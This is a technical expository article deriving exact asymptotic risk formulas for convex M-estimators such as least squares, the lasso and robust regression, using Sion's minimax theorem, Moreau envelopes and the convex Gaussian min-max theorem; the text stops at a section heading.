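# Exact risk formulas from small convex-concave min-max problems, and when the saddle point is unique

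## What is an exact risk formula, and what must one know to follow its derivation?

The risk of a fitted model is its expected error. For many convex learning methods trained on random data, this error converges to a fixed number as the dataset grows. An exact risk formula gives that number, including the constants. Statisticians have such formulas for least squares, the lasso, robust regression and several classifiers. A fit may involve thousands of parameters and a random matrix with millions of entries, but its limiting error can be found by solving a deterministic optimisation problem in a few real variables. The problem is to minimise a function over some of these variables and maximise it over the others.

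### The model and its error

Take the linear model y = Ax₀ + z. The vector y holds n observations, A is an n × p matrix of known features, x₀ holds the p unknown parameters, and z is noise. An M-estimator chooses the parameters that minimise a sum of losses over the data, possibly plus a penalty (or regulariser):

x̂ = argmin over x of Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ − aᵢᵀx) + λ Σⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the i-th row of A, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The loss ℓ(r) = ½r² with no penalty gives least squares. The loss |r| gives least absolute deviations, which is less sensitive to outliers. Squared loss with the penalty f(x) = |x| gives the lasso, which sets many parameters exactly to zero. Both ℓ and f must be convex.

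Papers scale A differently, and the formulas change accordingly. Throughout, the entries of A are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/p. The noise entries are independent copies of one random variable Z, whose distribution does not change with n, and σ² is the mean of Z² where that is finite. The entries of x₀ also stay of order one. Each row of A then has length close to 1, so the signal aᵢᵀx₀ stays comparable to the noise however large the problem becomes. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) uses this scaling. Other papers, such as *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (Malik and Hassibi, 2026), give the entries variance 1/n, which multiplies every squared parameter error by n/p.

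An exact risk formula gives the limit of the mean squared error ‖x̂ − x₀‖²/p in the proportional regime, where n and p grow together and the number of samples per parameter, n/p, approaches a fixed ratio δ. The error converges in probability to a constant α², which means that for any tolerance, the chance that it differs from α² by more than that tolerance goes to zero. The formula therefore describes the error on a single large dataset, without averaging over many. If a is a new row of features, then aᵀ(x̂ − x₀) has variance ‖x̂ − x₀‖²/p given the fit, so the expected squared error in predicting a new observation tends to α² + σ².

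### Three kinds of statement about the same error

In classical theory, p is fixed and n goes to infinity. Huber showed that in this setting the M-estimator is approximately normal with covariance V(AᵀA)⁻¹, where V = E[ψ(Z)²] / (E[ψ′(Z)])² and ψ is the derivative of the loss. With many samples per parameter, AᵀA is close to δ times the identity matrix, so the predicted error per parameter is V/δ. For least squares, ψ(r) = r and V = σ², so the classical prediction is σ²/δ.

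The exact limit for least squares without a penalty is σ²/(δ − 1), for δ above 1. The derivation comes later, but a standard fact about Gaussian matrices already makes the formula believable: for n > p + 1 the mean error is exactly σ²p/(n − p − 1). With σ² = 1:

| δ | Exact limit 1/(δ − 1) | Classical prediction 1/δ | Mean error at p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
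| 10 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.111 |

At ten samples per parameter, the classical answer is about 10% too low, which many people could accept. At two it is too low by a factor of two, and at 1.1 by a factor of eleven. The limiting formula is already accurate at p = 100, except close to δ = 1, where the error grows without bound and convergence is slower. This is fairly typical, since in simulations by Thrampoulidis and colleagues the limiting formulas became accurate at dimensions of a few hundred, and sometimes a few tens.

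For least squares, the closed form explains the discrepancy. For general losses, the explanation came in 2013, when El Karoui and four colleagues found by simulation and heuristic argument that the estimated coefficients carry extra Gaussian noise missing from the classical formula. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (Donoho and Montanari, 2013) then proved this for smooth, strongly convex losses. The extra noise arises because, with this many parameters, errors in estimating all the others affect the estimate of each one. The effective noise is Z + αG, where G is an independent standard normal variable and α depends on the loss, on δ and on the distribution of Z. As δ grows, α shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to Huber's.

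Their worked example shows the size of the effect. It used n = 1000 and p = 200, so δ = 5, with standard normal noise except that 5% of the entries equal 10. The loss was Huber's, which is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold (here 3) and linear beyond it. Converted to variance 1/p, the mean squared error of the fit was about 0.52, compared with 0.31 from the classical formula and about 0.47 for the exact limit. With 200 parameters and around 50 outliers, one random draw can easily differ from the limit by about 10%, as it does here.

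The best loss also changes when p is proportional to n. In classical theory it is minus the logarithm of the noise density, which gives maximum likelihood. Donoho and Montanari show that this loss no longer gives the most efficient estimator.

Much of the work on high-dimensional estimation instead proves upper bounds on the error, such as C·σ²/δ, without determining the constant C. For unpenalised least squares with δ ≥ 2, C = 2 works in the limit, as the table suggests, but in general C is unknown or far too large. As Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out, one cannot use such bounds to decide which of two losses is better, or which λ to choose, because the difference between the candidates is in the constant. However, the bounds hold under much weaker conditions on A than the independent Gaussian entries assumed for the exact limits.

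In the proportional regime there is another reason to want the constant. There are only about δ observations per parameter, however large n becomes, so the error usually does not go to zero. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) gives this as its reason for seeking a sharp formula, since when consistency (error tending to zero) is impossible, one can study only the error's limiting value and not the rate at which it vanishes. Outside that paper's setting there are exceptions. Bellec and Koriyama (2024), in *Existence of Solutions to the Nonlinear Equations Characterizing the Precise Error*, locate a threshold in δ beyond which a robust estimator recovers x₀ exactly. Least absolute deviations can do this when a fixed share of the observations has no noise.

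### Convexity and saddle points

A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph: f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v) for all u, v and all t between 0 and 1. It is strictly convex if the inequality is strict whenever u ≠ v and 0 < t < 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex.

A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, because if it had two, its value at their midpoint would be lower still. It may have none, as with eᵘ, which is strictly convex but never reaches its infimum of 0. Strict convexity is also not necessary for uniqueness, since |u| is not strictly convex but has a single minimiser. Existence and uniqueness are separate questions for min-max problems too.

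Now let F(x, y) depend on two real numbers (not the parameters and data above), with x chosen to make F small and y to make it large. F is convex-concave if it is convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x. A saddle point is a pair (x⋆, y⋆) from which neither side can improve by moving alone:

F(x⋆, y) ≤ F(x⋆, y⋆) ≤ F(x, y⋆) for all x and y.

The standard example is F = x² − y². Its graph has a minimum at 0 along the x-axis and a maximum at 0 along the y-axis, so the origin is a saddle point. It is the only one because F is strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y.

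The function F = xy is linear in each variable, so it is neither strictly convex in x nor strictly concave in y. On the whole plane the origin is still the only saddle point, because if x⋆ were nonzero, changing y could increase F without limit, and if y⋆ were nonzero, changing x could decrease F without limit. If both variables are restricted to the interval from 0 to 1, however, every pair (0, y⋆) is a saddle point, so the minimising x is unique but the maximising y can be any value in the interval. This would be enough for risk formulas, because α is one of the minimised variables and the others matter only for finding it.

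### Sion's theorem

Derivations of exact formulas repeatedly swap a minimum and a maximum, which in general can change the value. The max-min never exceeds the min-max, since the side that chooses second can respond to the first choice. The two differ, for example, when x is chosen to minimize and y to maximize F = (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1. If x is chosen first, the best choice is ½ and the value is ¼. If y is chosen first, x can match it and the value is 0. The usual conditions for swapping include concavity in y, but this F is convex in y.

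John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference for bilinear functions on simplices, the case that matters for two-player games. The version that high-dimensional statistics relies on is from Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*. Let X and Y be convex sets, at least one of them compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded). Let F be quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x, and quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y. Then

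inf over x of sup over y of F(x, y) = sup over y of inf over x of F(x, y).

A function is quasi-convex if, for any given level, the set of points where it stays below that level is convex. Every convex function is quasi-convex, and every continuous function is both upper and lower semicontinuous, so for a continuous convex-concave F only the compactness needs checking. *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) proves the result in under three pages without fixed-point theorems. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) is gentler and proves a simplified form of a related theorem by Ky Fan at undergraduate level.

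Without compactness, swapping the min and the max can change the value, even when the function is convex-concave. For example, x + y is linear in each variable and therefore convex-concave, but if x and y range over the whole real line, then min_x max_y (x + y) is +∞ while max_y min_x (x + y) is −∞. The variables in a risk formula typically range over half-lines such as α ≥ 0, which are not compact, so a careful proof must first show that restricting them to bounded sets does not change the result.

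Sion's theorem proves that the two values are equal, but a saddle point need not exist if only one of the sets is compact. For example, F = −e^(−y), with x between 0 and 1 and y any real number, has value 0 in both orders, but no y attains it. If both sets are compact and F is continuous, a saddle point exists, but it need not be unique. The constant function F = 0 satisfies every hypothesis of the theorem, and every pair (x, y) is a saddle point.

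### Moreau envelopes and proximal operators

The last tool is a way of smoothing a convex function, which Jean-Jacques Moreau developed in the 1960s. For a convex f and a parameter τ > 0, the Moreau envelope of f at u is

e(u; τ) = min over v of { (u − v)²/(2τ) + f(v) },

and the proximal operator prox(u; τ) is the v that attains the minimum. The point v strikes a compromise between staying near u and making f small, and a larger τ makes distance cheaper. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, collect the basic facts. The minimiser always exists and is unique, because the squared distance makes the bracket strongly convex. The envelope has the same minimisers as f, and it is differentiable even where f has corners, with derivative (u − prox(u; τ))/τ.

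For f(v) = ½v², setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives (v − u)/τ + v = 0. Hence

prox(u; τ) = u/(1 + τ) and e(u; τ) = u²/(2(1 + τ)).

Smoothing a parabola gives a flatter parabola.

For f(v) = |v|, suppose first that the minimiser is positive. Then (v − u)/τ + 1 = 0, so v = u − τ, which is indeed positive only if u > τ. The negative case mirrors this, and for u between −τ and τ the minimiser sits at the corner, v = 0. So prox(u; τ) moves u towards zero by τ and stops at zero, an operation known as soft thresholding. Substituting back,

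e(u; τ) = u²/(2τ) if |u| ≤ τ, and |u| − τ/2 otherwise.

This is again Huber's loss, up to scale, with a small parabola replacing the corner of the absolute value. For τ = 1, the proximal point is 2 and the envelope is 2.5 when u = 3, and they are 0 and 0.125 when u = 0.5.

Envelopes appear in risk formulas because the loss ℓ and the noise Z enter the limit together, through an average of the form E[e(αG + Z; τ) − ℓ(Z)], where e is the envelope of ℓ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call this average the expected Moreau envelope. Besides smoothing, averaging over G and Z makes the function jointly strictly convex in α and τ under mild conditions on ℓ and Z, even for ℓ(r) = |r|, which is not strictly convex.

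### From a random matrix to a number

Suppose n = 1000 and p = 500. The M-estimator is the solution to a random optimization problem whose matrix A has 500,000 entries. The min-max form of this problem is called the primary problem. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) pairs it with an auxiliary problem, still random and high-dimensional, in which two Gaussian vectors with 1,500 entries in total replace A. As n and p grow, the auxiliary problem approaches the scalar problem, a deterministic min-max problem with four variables in the general case of Thrampoulidis and colleagues and fewer in simple cases. Solving the scalar problem gives α², which is 1 for least squares with σ² = 1 and these dimensions.

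The final step in the derivation by Thrampoulidis and colleagues requires the scalar problem to have a unique minimiser in α. Bellec and Koriyama stress that this condition is important and that earlier work had verified it for only a few combinations of loss and penalty.

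## How does the min-max theorem replace a random matrix by two random vectors?

The CGMT applies to problems in which the random matrix A appears only in a product of the form uᵀAw. In an M-estimator, A appears inside the loss, so we must first rewrite the problem in that form.

Replace the parameters x by the error w = x − x₀. The residual y − Ax becomes z − Aw, and the length of the minimising w is what a risk formula has to predict. (Nobody could solve the problem in this form, because x₀ and z are unknown. It serves only the analysis.) Then write the loss as a maximum. A convex function is the upper edge of all the lines or planes that lie below it, and for squared loss this gives

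½‖r‖² = max over u of { uᵀr − ½‖u‖² },

with the maximum at u = r. For a general convex loss L, the conjugate L*(u) = sup over r of {uᵀr − L(r)} takes the place of ½‖u‖². Putting r = z − Aw turns the M-estimator into

min over w, max over u of { −uᵀAw + uᵀz − L*(u) + λ Σⱼ f(x₀ⱼ + wⱼ) }.

The minus sign in front of uᵀAw does not matter, because −A has the same distribution as A. The other terms do not contain A, and their sum is convex in w and concave in u.

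### The primary and the auxiliary problem

Let G = √p·A, so that the entries of G are independent standard normal variables. The primary problem is

Φ = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) },

where S_w and S_u are the sets of allowed values and ψ collects everything that does not involve G. The auxiliary problem keeps the same sets and the same ψ:

φ = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u of { ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u) }.

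Here g and h are independent vectors with n and p standard normal entries, respectively. For an M-estimator, the Gaussian terms in both problems have a factor of 1/√p. The auxiliary problem is easier because g multiplies only u and h multiplies only w. Once the lengths of w and u are fixed, good directions for them are often easy to find. This is not feasible when a full matrix multiplies both vectors.

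Yehoram Gordon proved the underlying comparison in 1985, generalising older inequalities of Slepian and Fernique, and derived a min-max form of it in 1988. In his version u ranged over the unit sphere and ψ depended on w alone. Later papers, such as *Sharp Asymptotics and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary Models* (2020), use a slight reformulation with general compact sets and a ψ that may depend on both u and w. Gordon's inequality bounds Φ only from below. For years this was enough to work out how many observations suffice to recover a sparse vector, but not to determine the error exactly.

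Convexity supplied the missing bound. Stojnic (2013), in *A framework to characterize performance of LASSO algorithms*, combined Gordon's inequality with convex duality to find the limit of the lasso's worst-case error. Later that year, Oymak, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2013), in *The Squared-Error of Generalized LASSO*, extended the idea to general convex penalties. They used Gordon's inequality three times: to bound the optimal cost from below, to bound it from above through the dual problem, and to show that any error other than the predicted one would raise the cost. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, combined these steps into a single theorem, the CGMT, so that applying it requires analysing only the auxiliary problem.

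### Gordon's comparison

At first sight the two objectives have little in common. For fixed w and u, the variable uᵀGw has variance ‖w‖²‖u‖², while ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw has twice that. Gordon's inequality therefore compares the auxiliary problem with a modified primary problem, which contains one more independent standard normal variable γ. Define

X(w, u) = uᵀGw + γ‖w‖‖u‖,
Y(w, u) = ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw.

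Both now have mean 0 and variance 2‖w‖²‖u‖². Take a second pair (w′, u′) and compute the covariances. Distinct entries of G are independent, so only products of an entry with itself contribute to the mean of (uᵀGw)(u′ᵀGw′), which comes to (w·w′)(u·u′). Treating the other terms in the same way gives

Cov(X, X′) = (w·w′)(u·u′) + ‖w‖‖w′‖‖u‖‖u′‖,
Cov(Y, Y′) = ‖w‖‖w′‖(u·u′) + ‖u‖‖u′‖(w·w′).

The difference factors:

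Cov(X, X′) − Cov(Y, Y′) = (‖w‖‖w′‖ − w·w′)(‖u‖‖u′‖ − u·u′).

Neither factor is negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the covariance is always at least as large for X as for Y. For example, if all four vectors have length 1, w is orthogonal to w′, and u is orthogonal to u′, then the covariance is 1 for X and 0 for Y. If w = w′, the first factor is zero and the covariances are equal.

That last case explains a good deal. For any single w, the values of X over all u have the same joint distribution as the values of Y, and so the maximum over u of X + ψ has the same distribution as the maximum of Y + ψ. The two problems differ only in how these maxima vary together as w changes. Roughly speaking, they move together more closely for X, and the minimum of variables that move together tends to be higher. The smaller of two independent standard normal variables averages about −0.56, for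 example, while the smaller of two identical copies averages 0. Gordon's theorem makes this precise. For every number c,

Pr( min over w, max over u of {X + ψ} < c ) ≤ Pr( φ ≤ c ).

Gordon's comparison theorem applies to finitely many values of w and u. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi extend it to compact sets by covering the sets with a finite grid and letting the spacing shrink. Moving w or u to the nearest grid point changes X by at most a random constant times the spacing, and changes ψ only slightly because ψ is continuous. The theorem requires bounded sets for this step.

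### The factor 2

The extra term γ‖w‖‖u‖ has to go. M-estimators do not contain it, and it spoils convexity even when ψ is convex-concave. Removing it takes only a symmetry argument. With probability ½, and independently of G, the variable γ is negative. The extra term then lowers the objective (or leaves it unchanged) at every pair (w, u), so the modified optimal value is at most Φ. Whenever Φ < c and γ < 0, the modified value is therefore below c too, which means that its chance of being below c is at least ½ Pr(Φ < c). Combining this with Gordon's bound,

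Pr(Φ < c) ≤ 2 Pr(φ ≤ c).

Doubling the probability costs almost nothing, since the bound is of interest only when the right-hand side is close to zero.

The best-known application is to the smallest singular value of G, which measures how close G comes to sending some nonzero vector to zero. It equals the minimum of ‖Gw‖ over unit vectors w, or equivalently

min over ‖w‖ = 1, max over ‖u‖ = 1 of uᵀGw.

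This is a primary problem with ψ = 0. Its auxiliary problem is to minimise and maximise gᵀu + hᵀw over the same unit vectors. The best u points along g and the best w points against h, so φ = ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √p. For n > p, the one-sided bound then gives

Pr( smallest singular value < √n − √p − t ) ≤ 4 exp(−t²/4) for t > 0.

With n = 1000 and p = 500, √n − √p is about 9.26. For t = 5, the smallest singular value falls below 4.26 with probability under 1%. The central value √n − √p, divided by √p, tends to √δ − 1. This limit reaches zero at δ = 1, where the error of unpenalised least squares diverges.

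The CGMT cannot give a matching upper bound here, because the unit sphere is not convex. The lower bound is still tight, since Bai and Yin's 1993 limit theorem, proved by other means, gives the same limiting value.

### How convexity gives the other side

Now suppose that S_w and S_u are convex as well as compact, and that ψ is convex-concave. Adding uᵀGw, which is linear in each variable, keeps the objective convex-concave, so a minimax theorem such as Sion's allows the minimum and maximum to change places:

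Φ = max over u, min over w of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) }.

Multiplying by −1 turns this into a min-max problem again, with u now as the minimised variable:

−Φ = min over u, max over w of { −uᵀGw − ψ(w, u) }.

Since −G has the same distribution as G, this is another primary problem, with the roles of u and w exchanged and −ψ in place of ψ. The one-sided bound applies to it directly. Undoing the negation, and using the fact that −g and −h are distributed like g and h, one finds

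Pr(Φ > c) ≤ 2 Pr( max over u, min over w of {‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u)} ≥ c ).

The right-hand side contains the auxiliary problem with its minimum and maximum in the wrong order. Sion's theorem is no help in reversing them, because the auxiliary objective is generally not convex-concave (if gᵀu is negative, ‖w‖gᵀu is concave in w). But a max-min value never exceeds the corresponding min-max value, and here that inequality points in the useful direction. It follows that Pr(Φ > c) ≤ 2 Pr(φ ≥ c). Together the two bounds say that, for any number μ and any t > 0,

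Pr(|Φ − μ| > t) ≤ 2 Pr(|φ − μ| ≥ t).

For every finite n and p, if φ concentrates around μ, so does Φ. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi also show that φ always concentrates around its mean. If every w in S_w has length at most R_w and every u in S_u has length at most R_u, then Φ differs from the mean of φ by more than t with probability at most 4 exp(−t²/(4R_w²R_u²)).

This argument uses convexity only to justify exchanging the min and max in the primary problem. If another argument justified the exchange for a particular non-convex problem, the upper bound would hold there too.

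### From the optimal cost to the error

So far the theorem gives only the minimum value, and two functions can have the same minimum value but different minimisers. To learn about the minimiser, one takes the set of errors believed not to contain it and shows that the objective's minimum over that set is larger than its overall minimum.

Let α* be the predicted error scale and ε a tolerance. The excluded set E contains every w in S_w for which ‖w‖/√p differs from α* by at least ε. Let Φ_E and φ_E be the optimal values of the two problems when w is restricted to E. If Φ_E is larger than Φ, no minimiser of the primary problem is in E, so the error scale of the fit is within ε of α*.

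The condition in Thrampoulidis and colleagues' 2016 paper on M-estimators is that there are constants a and b, with b ≥ a + 3η for some η > 0, such that φ < a + η and φ_E > b − η each hold with probability at least 1 − q. The upper bound from convexity then gives Φ ≤ a + η, except with probability at most 2q. Gordon's lower bound, applied to the restricted problem, gives Φ_E ≥ b − η ≥ a + 2η, except with probability at most 2q. Both bounds therefore hold with probability at least 1 − 4q, and when they do, every minimiser lies outside E.

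Least squares shows how this works in numbers. Minimising ‖y − Ax‖ gives the same fit as minimising its square and leads to a simpler auxiliary problem, in which u ranges over the unit ball and ψ = uᵀz. Fix ‖w‖ = α√p. The best u points along αg + z, whose length is about √n·√(α² + σ²), and the best w points against h. Divided by √p, the auxiliary cost at error scale α therefore tends to

d(α) = √δ·√(α² + σ²) − α

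wherever this is positive. For δ = 2 and σ = 1, the minimum is d(1) = 1, which agrees with the exact limit σ²/(δ − 1) = 1 for the squared error. The value of the minimum is right too, since the residual sum of squares in a regression averages σ²(n − p), which here equals p. At α = 0.8 the cost is about 1.011 and at α = 1.2 about 1.009. Because d is convex, every error scale outside that interval costs at least 1.009. A fit with such an error would be paying 1.009 when 1 was available, so in the limit it cannot be the minimiser.

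The small gap limits what the argument can prove at moderate dimensions. With p = 500, the optimal value of the auxiliary problem varies by about 0.05 between random draws, several times the gap of 0.009, so the theorem in this form guarantees nothing about the error. Yet the exact mean squared error for n = 1000 and p = 500 is 500/499, almost identical to the limit. The argument is loose because it bounds φ and φ_E separately, although they depend on the same g and h and tend to rise and fall together.

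E is not convex, because it consists of a ball and a surrounding shell with a gap between them, and the midpoint of two vectors in the shell can fall in the gap. The argument still works because it needs only a lower bound on Φ_E, and Gordon's half of the theorem requires compactness but not convexity. The upper bound needs convexity, but it is used only for the unrestricted problem. Zhang and Li (2026) make this point explicitly when they restate the theorem in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*.

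E doesn't have to involve the length of w. For example, one could get an exact formula for the proportion of parameters with the wrong sign by excluding every w for which that proportion differs from a predicted value. Zhang and Li exclude solutions whose coordinates have the wrong distribution, which gives them the limiting distribution of the whole solution. The 2014 version of the theorem dealt only with norms, and required the auxiliary cost to grow at least quadratically as the norm moved away from its optimal value.

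The argument needs a unique α*. If the limiting auxiliary cost has the same minimum at two error scales, and E contains everything outside a neighbourhood of one of them, then E contains the other, and the gap between a and b disappears. The theorem still gives the optimal cost, but it no longer determines the error.

In noiseless least squares (σ = 0) at δ = 1, the scalar cost is d(α) = α − α = 0 for every α, so its minimiser is not unique. If n = p, the equations y = Ax almost surely have a single solution and the error is zero. If n = p − 1, the ratio n/p still tends to 1, but the equations have infinitely many solutions, with errors of every size. No formula that depends only on δ can therefore give the error. Only the error scale has to be unique, so there can be several minimisers w as long as their lengths, divided by √p, approach the same limit. The conditions that make α* unique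 are a separate question about the scalar problem.

### What the theorem requires

The entries of G must be independent standard normal variables, because the comparison uses covariances, which determine the joint distribution only for Gaussian variables. The noise z and the true parameters x₀ can have other distributions, or be fixed, if they are independent of G. One can treat them as constants inside ψ, apply the theorem, and then average over them. The two-sided bound also requires S_w and S_u to be compact and convex, and ψ to be continuous and convex-concave.

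Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2015), in *Isotropically Random Orthogonal Matrices*, adapted the method to matrices with orthonormal rows. Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, applied the theorem repeatedly to handle correlated features. Gordon's half of the theorem still applies to problems that are not convex. Zhang and Li spell out a more modest extension, which allows extra minimised variables that G does not multiply. This is convenient for M-estimators, where one often prefers to keep the residual vector as a separate variable.

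M-estimators do not satisfy the compactness condition, since w can be any vector in p dimensions and u is often unbounded too. Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore first confine w to a ball ‖w‖ ≤ K√p, with K any constant larger than α*. One can choose K before analyzing the random problem, even though it depends on the error one is trying to find, because α* comes from solving the deterministic scalar problem.

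The excluded-set argument then shows that, with high probability, the minimiser of the confined problem has an error scale within ε of α*, so it lies strictly inside the ball. Removing the ball does not produce a minimiser whose error scale is more than ε away from α*. If it did, then by convexity the objective along the segment from the confined minimiser to this other one would never exceed its value at the confined minimiser. Some point on that segment would still be inside the ball but have an error scale more than ε away from α*. That point would also minimise the confined problem, which the excluded-set argument rules out.

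Confining u requires an assumption about the loss or the noise. At the optimum, each uᵢ is a slope of the loss ℓ at the i-th residual. For least absolute deviations, these slopes lie between −1 and 1 whatever the noise, so ‖u‖ is at most √n. For least squares, u is the residual vector, whose length is at most ‖z‖ plus the largest singular value of A times ‖w‖. That singular value stays bounded as n and p grow, so ‖u‖ is of order √n as long as the noise has finite variance. Cauchy noise has infinite variance, so this argument fails for least squares, but it still works for least absolute deviations and Huber's loss.

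For some problems, no ball contains all the minimisers. For example, least squares with no penalty and fewer observations than parameters (δ < 1) has infinitely many minimisers, some arbitrarily far from x₀. The scalar problem has no unique minimiser in this case either, because the limiting auxiliary cost is zero at every sufficiently large α.

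## How is the simpler problem reduced to a few scalars?

The auxiliary problem has as many unknowns as the primary one, but they are easier to eliminate. Some of the unknown vectors affect the objective only through their lengths, and optimizing over the rest splits into one-dimensional problems, one per coordinate. Averaging over the coordinates removes the randomness and leaves a deterministic problem in four scalars.

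### Fixing the lengths and choosing the directions

Write the M-estimator in terms of the error w, as before, but keep the residuals r = z − Aw as separate variables. A dual variable u enforces this equation, because the maximum over u of uᵀ(z − Aw − r) is infinite unless r = z − Aw. The problem becomes

min over w and r, max over u of { −uᵀAw + uᵀ(z − r) + Σᵢ ℓ(rᵢ) + λ Σⱼ f(x₀ⱼ + wⱼ) }.

The matrix appears only in the first term. The other terms are convex in (w, r) and linear in u, so the CGMT applies. It replaces −uᵀAw by (‖w‖gᵀu − ‖u‖hᵀw)/√p. The signs are chosen for convenience.

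Set ‖w‖ = α√p and ‖u‖ = β√p, so α² is the squared error per parameter. With the length of u fixed, its direction affects only the term uᵀ(αg + z − r). This term is largest when u points along αg + z − r, where it equals β√p·‖αg + z − r‖.

Choosing the direction of w takes one more step, since w also appears inside f. Like the loss in the previous section, f is a maximum of linear functions, f(x) = max over s of {sx − f*(s)}, where f* is its conjugate. With one such s for each parameter, w enters only through −(βh − λs)ᵀw. The best w points along βh − λs and contributes −α√p·‖βh − λs‖. After division by p, the objective is

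β‖αg + z − r‖/√p + (1/p) Σᵢ ℓ(rᵢ) − α‖βh − λs‖/√p + (λ/p) Σⱼ (sⱼx₀ⱼ − f*(sⱼ)),

to be minimised over α and r and maximised over β and s.

This calculation chooses the direction of w after β and s, but the auxiliary problem chooses w first, and Sion's theorem does not justify the change. Thrampoulidis and colleagues get around this with a mixed order, in which β and s come first, then w and r, and the direction of u last. Its value is at most that of the min-max order and at least that of the full max-min order. Gordon's lower bound on the primary problem uses the min-max order, and the upper bound from convexity uses the max-min order, so both bounds still hold with the mixed order. After the directions are optimized out, the objective displayed above is convex in (α, r) and concave in (β, s), and Sion's theorem then allows the usual swaps of min and max.

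### From norms to Moreau envelopes

There are still n residuals and p slopes to eliminate. The obstacle is the two norms, since the length of a vector depends on all its coordinates at once. A squared length is just a sum, and for any nonzero vector a,

‖a‖ = min over τ > 0 of { τ/2 + ‖a‖²/(2τ) },

with the minimum at τ = ‖a‖. For ‖a‖ = 3, for example, τ = 2 gives 3.25, τ = 3 gives 3 and τ = 4 gives 3.125. The price of splitting each norm into coordinates is one extra scalar.

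Apply this to the first norm, calling the new variable τ_g. The terms containing rᵢ are then, up to the factor 1/p,

min over rᵢ of { (αgᵢ + zᵢ − rᵢ)²/(2τ_g/β) + ℓ(rᵢ) } = e_ℓ(αgᵢ + zᵢ; τ_g/β),

which is the Moreau envelope of the loss.

The second norm has a minus sign in front, so its new variable τ_h is maximised. To eliminate the slopes, use the dual form of the envelope, e_f(c; t) = max over s of {cs − ts²/2 − f*(s)}. Expanding the square (βhⱼ − λsⱼ)² and matching terms gives

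λ·e_f(x₀ⱼ + (αβ/τ_h)hⱼ; αλ/τ_h) − αβ²hⱼ²/(2τ_h).

Every remaining random quantity is now an average over coordinates, so it converges by the law of large numbers. For example, the average of hⱼ² tends to 1. The loss contributes a sum of n terms divided by p, which produces the factor δ in the final formula.

### The four-variable theorem

Let G and H now stand for single standard normal variables, independent of the noise Z and of X₀, a random variable with the distribution of the true parameters. The expected Moreau envelopes of the loss and the regulariser are

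L(c, τ) = E[e_ℓ(cG + Z; τ) − ℓ(Z)] and F(c, τ) = E[e_f(cH + X₀; τ) − f(X₀)].

Subtracting ℓ(Z) matters when the noise has heavy tails. For example, with ℓ(r) = |r| and Cauchy noise, the mean of |Z| is infinite, but the difference inside L is at most c|G| + τ/2 for c ≥ 0, so its mean is finite.

The scalar problem of Thrampoulidis and colleagues is

inf over α ≥ 0, τ_g > 0, sup over β ≥ 0, τ_h > 0 of

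D(α, τ_g, β, τ_h) = βτ_g/2 + δ·L(α, τ_g/β) − ατ_h/2 − αβ²/(2τ_h) + λ·F(αβ/τ_h, αλ/τ_h),

where terms with a zero denominator take their limiting values. Suppose this problem has a unique minimiser α\*. Then, for any fixed λ > 0, every minimiser x̂ of the M-estimator satisfies

‖x̂ − x₀‖²/p → α\*² in probability.

For separable losses and penalties, the remaining conditions are mild. Both ℓ and f are convex with minimum value 0 at 0, and f is finite somewhere on each side of 0. For every c, the slopes of ℓ at cG + Z and of f at cH + X₀ have finite mean square. X₀ has finite variance, and either Z also has finite variance or ℓ grows at most linearly. Neither function has to be smooth, and f = 0 covers the case without a penalty. Uniqueness usually follows from the strict convexity of L, provided the minimisers are bounded.

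The theorem also covers losses and penalties that do not split into coordinates, such as the loss √p·‖r‖ in the square-root lasso. L and F are then the limits of the averaged envelopes, and one must check that those limits exist and behave properly at the edges of their domains. The value of the scalar problem is the limit of the difference between the minimised cost and the cost at the true parameters, with that difference divided by p.

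Each of the four variables corresponds to a length in the auxiliary problem:

| Variable | Length at the optimum, divided by √p |
|---|---|
| α | the estimation error w |
| β | the dual vector u, whose entries are slopes of the loss at the residuals |
| τ_g | αg + z − r, the gap between the enlarged noise and the residuals |
| τ_h | βh − λs, where s holds slopes of the penalty |

### Why the problem is convex-concave

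The convex-concave structure of D is easier to see before eliminating r and s, because in the final formula α appears in a numerator with a minus sign and again inside F.

We first check convexity in (α, τ_g). For τ > 0, v²/τ is jointly convex in v and τ because it is the maximum over t of 2tv − t²τ, which is linear in (v, τ). The term ‖αg + z − r‖²/τ_g has the same form, so it is jointly convex in α, r and τ_g, and minimising it over r leaves a convex function of (α, τ_g). The other terms containing α, −ατ_h/2 and −α‖βh − λs‖²/(2τ_h), are linear in α, and the maximum over s of linear functions is convex.

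The objective is jointly concave in (β, τ_h). The term ‖βh − λs‖²/τ_h is jointly convex in β, s and τ_h and enters with a minus sign, so maximising over s leaves a concave function. The terms from the first norm are linear in β, and a minimum over r of linear functions is concave. These properties hold for every n and p and every draw of the random vectors. Averages and limits preserve them, so they also hold for D.

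### From pointwise to uniform limits

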